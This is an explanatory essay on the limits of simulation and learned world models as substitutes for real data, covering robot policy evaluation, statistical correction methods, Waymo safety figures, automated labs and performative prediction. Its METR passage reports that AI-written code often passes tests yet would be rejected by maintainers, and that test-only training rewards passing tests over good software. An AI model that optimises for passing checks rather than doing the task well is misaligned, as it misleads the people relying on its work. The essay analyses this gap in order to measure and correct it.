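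Hafner and colleagues avoided a similar bias in Dreamer 4. Half of the recordings they used to train the policy showed a player completing a task, but they left those out when training the dynamics model at that stage so that its predictions would not become too optimistic. Gao and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations also contain little of the variety in behavior that a model needs to learn how different actions turn out. For example, the demonstrations may never show what happens when a hand reaches for a cup and misses. Simulation Distillation dealt with this by deliberately adding mistakes to its simulated data.

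*BWM* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of including failures. Its Boundless World Model predicts video from a robot's actions, so researchers can run a policy inside the model and count how often the policy appears to succeed. They tested one fixed policy on six tasks, with 25 attempts per task on a real robot and 25 in each version of the model.

| Task | Success on the real robot | Model trained on successes only | Model trained on failures too |
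|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 64% | 100% | 88% |
| Opening a drawer | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| Stacking cups | 52% | 64% | 44% |
| Pushing a ball into a box | 32% | 96% | 36% |
| Pushing a block off a platform | 64% | 100% | 80% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 36% | 84% | 24% |
| Average | 51% | 87% | 59% |

The world model trained only on successes nearly always predicted that the ball would end up in the box, however badly the policy pushed it. Adding failures to the training data lowered the predicted success rate for that task from 96% to 36%, close to the real rate of 32%. The average error across the tasks fell from 37 percentage points to 15.

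The correlation between predicted and real success rates rose from about 0.16 to 0.908, but the second figure is based on only six pairs of numbers, one for each task. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.99. Because all six pairs come from the same policy, the correlation shows that the model could predict which tasks were hard for that policy. An engineer choosing between two policies needs to know which is better at the same task. Tan and colleagues also tested how well the model ranked five policies and found a correlation of 0.978, but they compared its predictions with results from a physics simulator, not a real robot.

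### Can generated demonstrations train a better policy?

Tan and colleagues also used the Boundless World Model to produce training data. They trained one policy on 50 real demonstrations per task, and others on the same demonstrations plus 40 generated by one of four learned simulators. Each policy attempted each of the six tasks 25 times on the real robot.

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
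| Real demonstrations only | 50.67% |
| With data from WorldGym | 46.67% |
| With data from Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 52.00% |
| With data from Ctrl-World | 53.33% |
| With data from the Boundless World Model | 71.00% |

With 150 trials per policy, the gap between the best two simulators is probably not due to chance, though training again might produce somewhat different policies. The 71% average includes a reported 58% success rate for wiping the whiteboard, which is impossible with 25 trials. If the true rate was 56% or 60%, the average would be 70.67% or 71.33%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

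Generated demonstrations add no evidence about the real robot, but they can still help. Without them, the policy would learn from only 50 demonstrations per task, whereas the world model that generates them has also learned from a large amount of general video. Results for the other three simulators show how much the world model's quality matters. For example, training on data from WorldGym cut success at folding a towel from 64% to 28%.

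This experiment shows that adding good generated data is better than adding no data, but no policy received 40 additional real demonstrations, so we can't tell how generated data compare with real data. An engineer could use that comparison to estimate how many real demonstrations a generated one can replace.

### Substitutes for robot data

The shortage of robot data explains the interest in substitutes. Gao and colleagues list the main robot data sets used in earlier world models. The five with known lengths total about 7,000 hours, less than ten months of one robot working around the clock. Companies also have their own data, such as the more than 10,000 hours used for π0.5. Hours are only a rough measure, since coverage matters too. The public data sets DROID and AgiBot-World differ widely in this respect: DROID has 350 hours from 564 scenes, while AgiBot-World has 2,900 hours from only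 106.

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues against relying on substitutes for real robot data. He compares simulation, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers to a spork, which works as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well. In his view, a robot can learn from a substitute only the behaviors that work both in the substitute setting and on the real robot, and that look similar enough in both. For example, a robot with a two-finger gripper cannot copy a person who picks up a coin with a fingernail.

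Levine argues that this problem gets worse as models improve, because a more powerful model is better at distinguishing substitute data from real robot data. It can learn one set of behaviors for human hands and another for grippers, with little transfer between them. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by editing the hands out of a video, but that also removes information the model could have used. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to a large body of robot data. His company relies on collecting such data, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

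Researchers who train on human video reply that objects behave in much the same way whoever moves them. A cup tips over when pushed near the rim, whether by a finger or a gripper. Gao and colleagues add that robot data cover the world's variety slowly, because a person has to operate the robot for every recording. They estimate that their human videos cover 96 times as many skills and 2,000 times as many scenes as the most varied public robot data. Inferring the actions also addresses part of Levine's objection, because nobody has to match human movements to robot movements by hand.

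The two sides agree more than they seem to, because DreamDojo and V-JEPA 2 both finish their training on robot data. They disagree about how much real practice the substitutes can replace. The most encouraging figure comes from Dreamer 4, where 100 hours of recorded actions gave most of the benefit of 2,541 hours. But the people in those recordings used the same mouse and keyboard commands as the program, so the program did not have to translate hand movements into gripper movements.

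## How much real testing shows that simulated results hold?

A simulator can run a robot's policy a million times overnight, but this only measures the policy's success rate in simulation. Without the simulator, measuring a real success rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 attempts on the robot. An engineer can also combine the two methods, using fewer real attempts to correct the simulated rate. How many attempts this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts the results of individual real attempts.

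### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose a simulated gripper succeeds in 91% of 10,000 attempts, each with a different part. An engineer then picks another 100 parts at random and tries each one both in the simulator and on the real robot. The simulated gripper picks up 88 of them and the real one picks up 78. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 10 points, so she subtracts 10 points from 91% and estimates that the real gripper would succeed 81% of the time. Her estimate is higher than the 78% she observed because these 100 parts were probably slightly harder than usual, since the simulated gripper picked up only 88% of them, compared with 91% of the first 10,000.

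Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. Their estimate of the true average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

Y<sub>i</sub> is the real result for part *i* (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and f(X<sub>i</sub>) is the simulated result for the same part. The first sum covers the N parts that the engineer tried only in simulation. The second average is the correction, and the 95% margin of error is

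$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the simulator's errors and of its results. Suppose that among the 100 parts, 12 succeeded only in simulation and 2 succeeded only in reality. The margin is then 7.1 points, compared with 8.1 for the real attempts alone. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which shrinks only with more real trials. Even with unlimited simulated attempts, the margin would still round to 7.1.

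The method works with any simulator, but the real trials have to be a fair sample of the situations the robot will face. If the engineer tests only the parts that happen to be on her desk, the correction may be wrong for other parts.

### What the correlation is worth

When the simulator predicts individual results poorly, subtracting its errors adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, notes that the original method can then do worse than real data alone, and presents a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. An older technique called control variates does this by multiplying the simulated results by a weight β. If F is the real result of a trial and G the simulated one, the variance that remains is

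$$\mathrm{Var}(F - \beta G) = \mathrm{Var}(F) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

This is smallest when β is Cov(F,G)/Var(G), and it then equals (1 − ρ²)Var(F), where ρ is the trial-by-trial correlation between real and simulated results. The average of the simulated results also has to be estimated. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that with *n* paired trials and *k* more in simulation only, the best weight gives the estimate a variance of

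$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

As *k* grows without limit, the variance falls toward 1 − ρ² times its value with real trials alone, so *n* paired trials give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) unpaired real trials.

| Correlation ρ | What 100 paired real trials count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 |

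The correlation between the gripper's simulated and real results was 0.55, so its 100 real attempts count as about 142. Without the weight, a simulator whose results vary as much as the real ones helps only if the correlation is above 0.5.

More simulation cannot replace the paired trials, because the engineer needs them to estimate the simulator's bias and its correlation with real results. A low correlation does not always mean that the simulator is bad. Suppose every part has an 80% chance of success and the simulator reproduces that chance exactly. The outcome of each attempt is then random and independent between the simulator and the robot, so the correlation ρ is zero. The simulated success rate is exactly right, but it saves the engineer no real trials, because she needs them to find out that it is right.

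### Results from robots and cars

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. The other was a version of π0 retrained on seven objects. Luo and colleagues tried control variates on recorded drives and on a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands.

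| Test | Paired real results | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, tomato policy | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, π0, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The two π0 tests differ only in one starting position, which was hard both in simulation and for the real arm. The simulated results separated that position from the easy ones, but did not predict which attempts from the easy positions would go badly. The correlation therefore applies to a particular set of tests, and an engineer cannot assume that it will hold for another set.

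A correlation of 0.72 should save nearly half the real trials, according to the formula. Badithela and colleagues saved less, probably because they did not adjust the weight and used conservative margins that are valid for any number of trials. When they reused their simulated results to imitate up to 50,000 extra trials with π0, the margin stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

In the driving test, 138 paired scenes and 781 more in simulation gave the same precision as 807 real scenes. A perfect simulator could have raised this only to 919, the total number of scenes, so more simulated scenes would have helped. However, the setup favored the simulator, which rebuilt each scene from the recording of a real drive and ran the same driving policy in it. A different policy would leave the recorded path, and the simulator might predict its results less well.

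For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But training the network used up 50 of the 200 paired trials, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than with the real trials alone.

### Testing robot policies in a video model

Building a physics simulation of every object is slow, so some researchers test policies in learned video models instead. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team retrained its video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see as the robot moves. The team ran eight versions of a policy in this model on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People then watched the generated eight-second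 videos and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

The team checked the predictions, including those for the altered scenes described below, in more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. It also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during contact. A correct ranking may be enough to choose which version of a policy to develop further, but an engineer needs the actual success rate to decide whether a robot is reliable enough for a factory.

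The team also edited images of the scenes to add things that the policies had not met in training. For the strongest policy, the model predicted that stray soft toys would reduce performance least, a colored cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Real results largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. But this correlation is between averages for a handful of conditions, and the Boundless World Model's 0.908 is between averages for six tasks. The formula for the number of real trials saved requires a trial-by-trial correlation, so neither figure can be used in it.

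Other video models overestimate success rates. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, with five real attempts for each combination, and found that both of its video models made the tasks look easier than they were. The standard model in *DreamTrue* (2026) tended to show successes after failed grasps. A model trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 points to 7.1, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. Since the bias can go either way, real trials are needed to find its direction as well as its size.

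A video model can be useful for finding failures even when the success rates it predicts are wrong. In one generated scene, a simulated robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. When Google DeepMind's team rebuilt the scene with props, the real robot showed the same unsafe behavior. A few real attempts can confirm such a failure, but it is much harder to show that no such failures remain.

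### The rule of three

Suppose a serious failure has probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, the engineer needs a record that would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate. Setting e<sup>−pn</sup> to 0.05 gives

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

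Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the gripper picks up 300 parts without breaking one, the engineer can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than 1 in 100. To get the limit down to 1 in a million, she would need 3 million picks without a break.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe as the average driver, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles (ln 20 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles.

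Control variates do not solve this problem. If none of the paired real trials ends in a failure, all the real results are the same, so their correlation with the simulated results cannot be estimated. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave the risk of rare, severe outcomes to future work. Simulation can still show which situations are dangerous. But to turn simulated crashes into a real crash rate, an engineer has to know how often those situations occur and how accurately the simulator reproduces them.

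### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has enough driverless mileage to use these calculations. In 2021, according to Understanding AI, the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million real miles without a human driver, according to its safety page. The page compares Waymo's crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same five areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

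| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

By the rule of three, 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to rule out the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. That puts Waymo's true rate below 0.03 per million miles with 95% confidence, so chance cannot explain the difference.

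Waymo's mileage almost equals RAND's figure but is still too low to support firm conclusions about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, with roughly a one-in-five chance of causing one or none. The national rate also includes rural roads and highways, which makes it a poor benchmark for city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Waymo's software also changes, and strictly speaking each mile is evidence only about the version that drove it.

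Waymo produced these figures itself and adjusted the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. An earlier Waymo study, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found similar reductions over 56.7 million miles, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction in those crashes is now 93%, over nearly five times as many miles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies must report even minor contact, so the institute counted only the crashes in federal records that it judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. On that basis, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*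 (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. It matters less for judging whether the streets are safer, because Waymo's cars share them with the drivers in that average.

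On this record, Waymo's software is now clearly better than the average human at avoiding crashes on city streets. That makes one of Timothy Lee's criticisms in Understanding AI out of date. He wrote that the software did not seem to have reached superhuman driving ability after thousands of simulated lifetimes of practice. Lee also wrote that the cars got confused by unusual traffic patterns and had trouble following directions from police officers. Crash rates cannot show whether those problems are solved, because a car can block an intersection without hitting anything. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Infobae that overall safety figures can understate traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual cases.

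The record also doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because the same software learned from both kinds of miles.

### Why an officer directing traffic is hard to simulate

Lee describes Waymo's road data as the "ground truth" that the company uses to evaluate and improve its simulator. Luo and colleagues' driving test shows how such an evaluation can work. Engineers rebuild a recorded scene, run the same driving software in it and compare the simulated drive with the real one. If the simulated car brakes where the real car did not, the simulated sensor images or the model of the car may be wrong.

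The check is harder when the software has changed. Suppose the new version brakes earlier than the recorded car did. If the car behind repeats its recorded path, it will crash into the braking car, though a real driver would probably have slowed down. The simulator therefore needs a model of how other people react.

Luo and colleagues compared a driving simulation in which other road users kept to fixed paths with one in which they reacted. They counted how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. The correlation between the two simulations was only about 0.43, so 100 paired trials would give no more precision than about 123 unpaired ones. Both were simulations, so the comparison shows that reactions matter but not that the simulated reactions were realistic.

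An officer directing traffic is especially hard to simulate. The car has to interpret a gesture, and the officer responds to what the car does, perhaps by repeating the gesture or stepping into the road. Lee argues that simulating this accurately would require simulating the officer's brain, but a simulator only has to predict what the officer will do, much as the box robot can predict a slide without modeling the floor's atoms. With enough recordings, it could learn the usual responses. But cars encounter far fewer officers than they do other cars, and each recording shows only how an officer responded to what one car did. If new software hesitates where the old software drove on, the recording does not show what the officer would have done next.

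## What if feedback is slow, indirect or changed by the agent?

The box robot sees where the box stops within seconds, the stopping point is exactly the outcome that matters, and pushing the box does not change the floor. Many tasks lack at least one of these advantages. A drug trial may take years, a test score may measure something other than the real goal, and people react to what an agent does, as the traffic officer reacts to a hesitating car. In such tasks, a learner can get plenty of real-world feedback and still correct its model slowly or wrongly.

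### Rounds take time, however many trials run at once

A round is a batch of trials that can all run at once because none depends on another's result. Money buys more trials per round, but each round still has to wait for the previous round's results. Thirty rounds of six months take 15 years, whether each contains ten trials or ten million.

Running more trials at once can sometimes reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 candidates, and each trial shows without error whether a dose works. Running *m* trials in a round divides the remaining range into *m* + 1 parts, so *r* rounds can search (*m* + 1)<sup>*r*</sup> doses. With one trial per round, the search takes up to ten rounds; with nine, it takes three.

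| Rounds | Trials per round | Total trials | Time at six months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 6 months |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 1 year |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 years |

A researcher who can run 999 trials finishes ten times sooner than one who can run only ten, because she can list every candidate in advance. But a mixture of 20 ingredients, each at one of five levels, has 95 trillion versions, so she would have to use early results to decide what to try next. Those results may also suggest an ingredient that wasn't on her list.

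Faster thinking shortens only part of each round. Suppose five of the six months go to waiting for animals to respond and one to planning and analysis. An AI system that planned instantly would cut the 30 rounds from 15 years to 12.5. Choosing better trials would save more time. If the system also needed only 15 rounds, the work would take 6.25 years. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, people on both sides of the dispute over fast AI progress mostly accept that such delays would remain. Its example is an AI system that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow aging.

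### An automated laboratory run by GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open cells). In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 search for cheaper mixtures. In each round, GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks prepared them and measured how much protein they made. GPT-5 then analyzed the results and planned the next round.

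The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 of the project's roughly 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Besides loading the robots, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, reformulated chemicals that the machines dispensed badly, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the lysate. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Cost and yield improved sharply in that round, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much each contributed.

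Part of the 40% saving also comes from using less lysate and DNA, which was apparently not GPT-5's choice. These two ingredients accounted for more than 90% of the previous record's cost. The standard protocol used the same amount of each in every mixture, and less than the previous record had used. With the older amounts and the new yield, the protein would have cost roughly $530 per gram, a saving of 24%.

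The reactions usually took about 20 hours, but an average round took a month, so better automation could probably make the rounds much shorter. The last three rounds took only two months in total. Automation could not speed up a study of aging in mice in the same way, because mice live for two or three years.

OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced detectable amounts of nine.

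### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside the gene for a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments.

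Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper with Claude while using it for his work. He was concerned that Anthropic had used the drafts to help train later versions of the model, but said he could not be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

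NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Coincidence is plausible because other groups study similar enzymes. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

Even if Claude had no help from Mestre's drafts, the discovery would take longer than 21 hours from scratch, because the agents searched DNA that other people had collected and sequenced, and Anthropic supported the finding with data from a 2022 experiment. Four years is not a fair comparison either, because Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and then studied them in detail.

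The search was also the part that computing could speed up most. Nobody has established what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results do not yet demonstrate gene editing. Finding out what the system does will take laboratory experiments, and some of them can't start until others have produced results.

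### When the score is not the goal

Researchers can shorten a delay by measuring something that responds sooner, such as a blood marker instead of how long patients live. But a treatment that improves the marker may not lengthen anyone's life.

GPT-5's laboratory relied on indirect feedback. The robots tested mixtures in the small wells of a plate, but the $422 figure comes from tubes that people filled by hand, where the reactions get more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures, the one cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. In the first three rounds, a second language model also graded GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades, so the grades were little help in choosing experiments.

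Automated tests give programmers fast feedback with little effort, but passing them is only part of writing good software. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, measured the gap between passing tests and writing good software. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects that scores each AI-written change by running tests.

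METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from three of the projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled up the AI systems' approval rates to allow for the maintainers' strictness. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the rates for passing the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes for poor style and others for breaking other code or not solving the problem.

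The AI systems may be capable of better work than the study shows, because they had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after comments. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025. Approval rates rose along with test scores, apparently about 10 points a year more slowly, but the evidence for a slower rise is weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

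The gap between the two measures is well established, though, and training a system only to pass the tests would give it little incentive to close that gap. Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, programmers often write them to check one particular solution.

An engineer could correct the test scores by having maintainers review a random sample, much as she corrected the simulated gripper's success rate with 100 real attempts. She would have to repeat the reviews after further training, because a system that gets better at passing tests may make different mistakes.

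### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein used a similar distinction to explain when people can trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not, because events are too irregular and the results come too late.

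In a wicked environment, people can learn something false from experience, not just learn little as they would in an irregular one. Hogarth's example was an early twentieth-century physician who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. Many of the healthy people he examined fell ill as he had predicted, because he had infected them. Each success gave him more reason to trust his method, so seeing more patients would only have made him surer of it. He could have found the mistake by diagnosing some patients without touching them.

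Whether an environment is kind also depends on the goal. Software tests are a kind environment for learning to pass tests, but they can mislead someone who wants to write code that maintainers will accept. A bank gets accurate records of who repays its loans, but if it lends only to people it considers safe, it never finds out how many of the others would have repaid.

### Predictions that change what they predict

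The way the physician made his predictions caused them to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. In examples from *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), route predictions cause traffic jams that make the predictions wrong, and a job center gives training to people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed, which lowers their risk.

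Suppose that 6% of a bank's borrowers default at its lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to charge more, which raises the default rate by half a point. From its records of low-rate loans, the bank predicts 6%. It raises its rates accordingly, and 9% default. It retrains its model and predicts 9%, and 10.5% default. The next figure is 11.25%, and the sequence approaches 12%, where the prediction finally matches the outcome. In general, repeated retraining follows the rule

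$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here D(θ<sub>t</sub>) is the distribution of data when the model with parameters θ<sub>t</sub> is in use, and ℓ is the loss, which measures prediction error. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model, as happens at 12%.

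The bank's predictions settle because each point of predicted risk changes the default rate by less than a point. If each point raised it by 1.2 points, the predictions would go from 6% to 13% to 22% and keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes with the data or the parameters. For the bank, with a squared-error loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable prediction. When ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may still settle in a particular case, but it can also fail completely.

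Repeated retraining may never settle if people react abruptly to predictions. Suppose an app predicts that the north road will be clear, so every driver takes it and it jams. After retraining, the app predicts that the south road will be clear, so that road jams next, and the predictions alternate forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that abrupt reactions are common. For example, physicians may treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold.

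Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. They prove that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), some such mixture is always stable to within an error δ, however people react. Apart from minor factors, finding it takes a number of deployments proportional to *d* ln(1/δ), where *d* is the number of parameters. They count deployments separately from data because a social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of observations a day but introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year. The bank is also limited by deployments. If it takes two years to learn whether a borrower will default, the bank needs three retrainings, which take six years, to get within a percentage point of 12%, no matter how many borrowers it has.

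A stable model is not necessarily a good one. If the app recommended each road on a random half of days, no single recommendation would have done better on the resulting data, but one road would still jam every day. The bank's prediction of 12% is accurate only because its own rates have doubled the number of defaults. If the bank always predicted 0% and charged its lowest rate, 6% would default, and its average squared error would fall from 0.11 to 0.06. Retraining never produces that model, because each new model is fitted to past data without accounting for how it will change future data.

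### Can a simulator anticipate a market?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that for some tasks, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce the practice data, because the data do not exist until people in a market make their choices. He connects this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices combine knowledge that is scattered among many people and that no central planner could collect. Reed calls this part of his argument more speculative than the rest.

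An outcome that has not happened yet can still be predicted to the extent that what is already known determines it. A robot can predict how far a box will slide before shoving it. A shop with years of sales records can forecast next week's milk sales without knowing what any particular customer will want. It knows much less about how a new kind of drink will sell. Surveys would help, but customers who have never tasted the drink may not know whether they will like it.

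Simulation also remains possible when people react to the agent's actions. The bank could have predicted 12% from the start if it had known how borrowers would respond to its rates. A model can even change a market to match its predictions. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on an option-pricing formula that "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

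But the bank has to learn how borrowers respond, which is harder because competitors also change their methods. Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. That assumption can fail in a market, where a price cut that wins customers this year may start a price war next year.

Reed compares a superintelligent system leaving the data center to his experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and his plans fail within minutes of the start. His experience is weaker evidence than it seems, because he prepares without practicing against opponents. The game has written rules, so a program could play it against itself millions of times. It might still misjudge how particular people bargain, since it would have practiced only against copies of itself.

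Reed is right that some evidence about customers and competitors can come only from the market. But he does not show that collecting it always takes a lot of data or a long time, and he measures neither. A week of sales in one town might be enough to correct the forecast for the new drink, but the shop can't observe a competitor's response until the competitor acts.

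## Would a better learning algorithm remove the need for real data?

People are more sample-efficient than today's AI systems, meaning they learn most skills from far less experience. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person might correct its world model from a few real observations, and the shortage of robot recordings would matter much less. Forecasters, researchers and journalists disagree about how soon AI systems could learn this efficiently and how much real data they would still need.

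### Does physics work like the rules of chess?

Timothy Lee's doubts about simulated rockets are part of his broader argument in Understanding AI that simulation cannot replace collecting real data, because engineers need that data to make a simulator realistic. Judging by Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2024), he published this at the start of 2024, before most of the learned simulators described earlier existed. One of his examples is an AI system that plans an invasion of Taiwan by practicing in simulated wars. It would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan's allies have secret weapons and how the American public would react. It could not deduce these facts from first principles, and China cannot stage practice invasions to find out.

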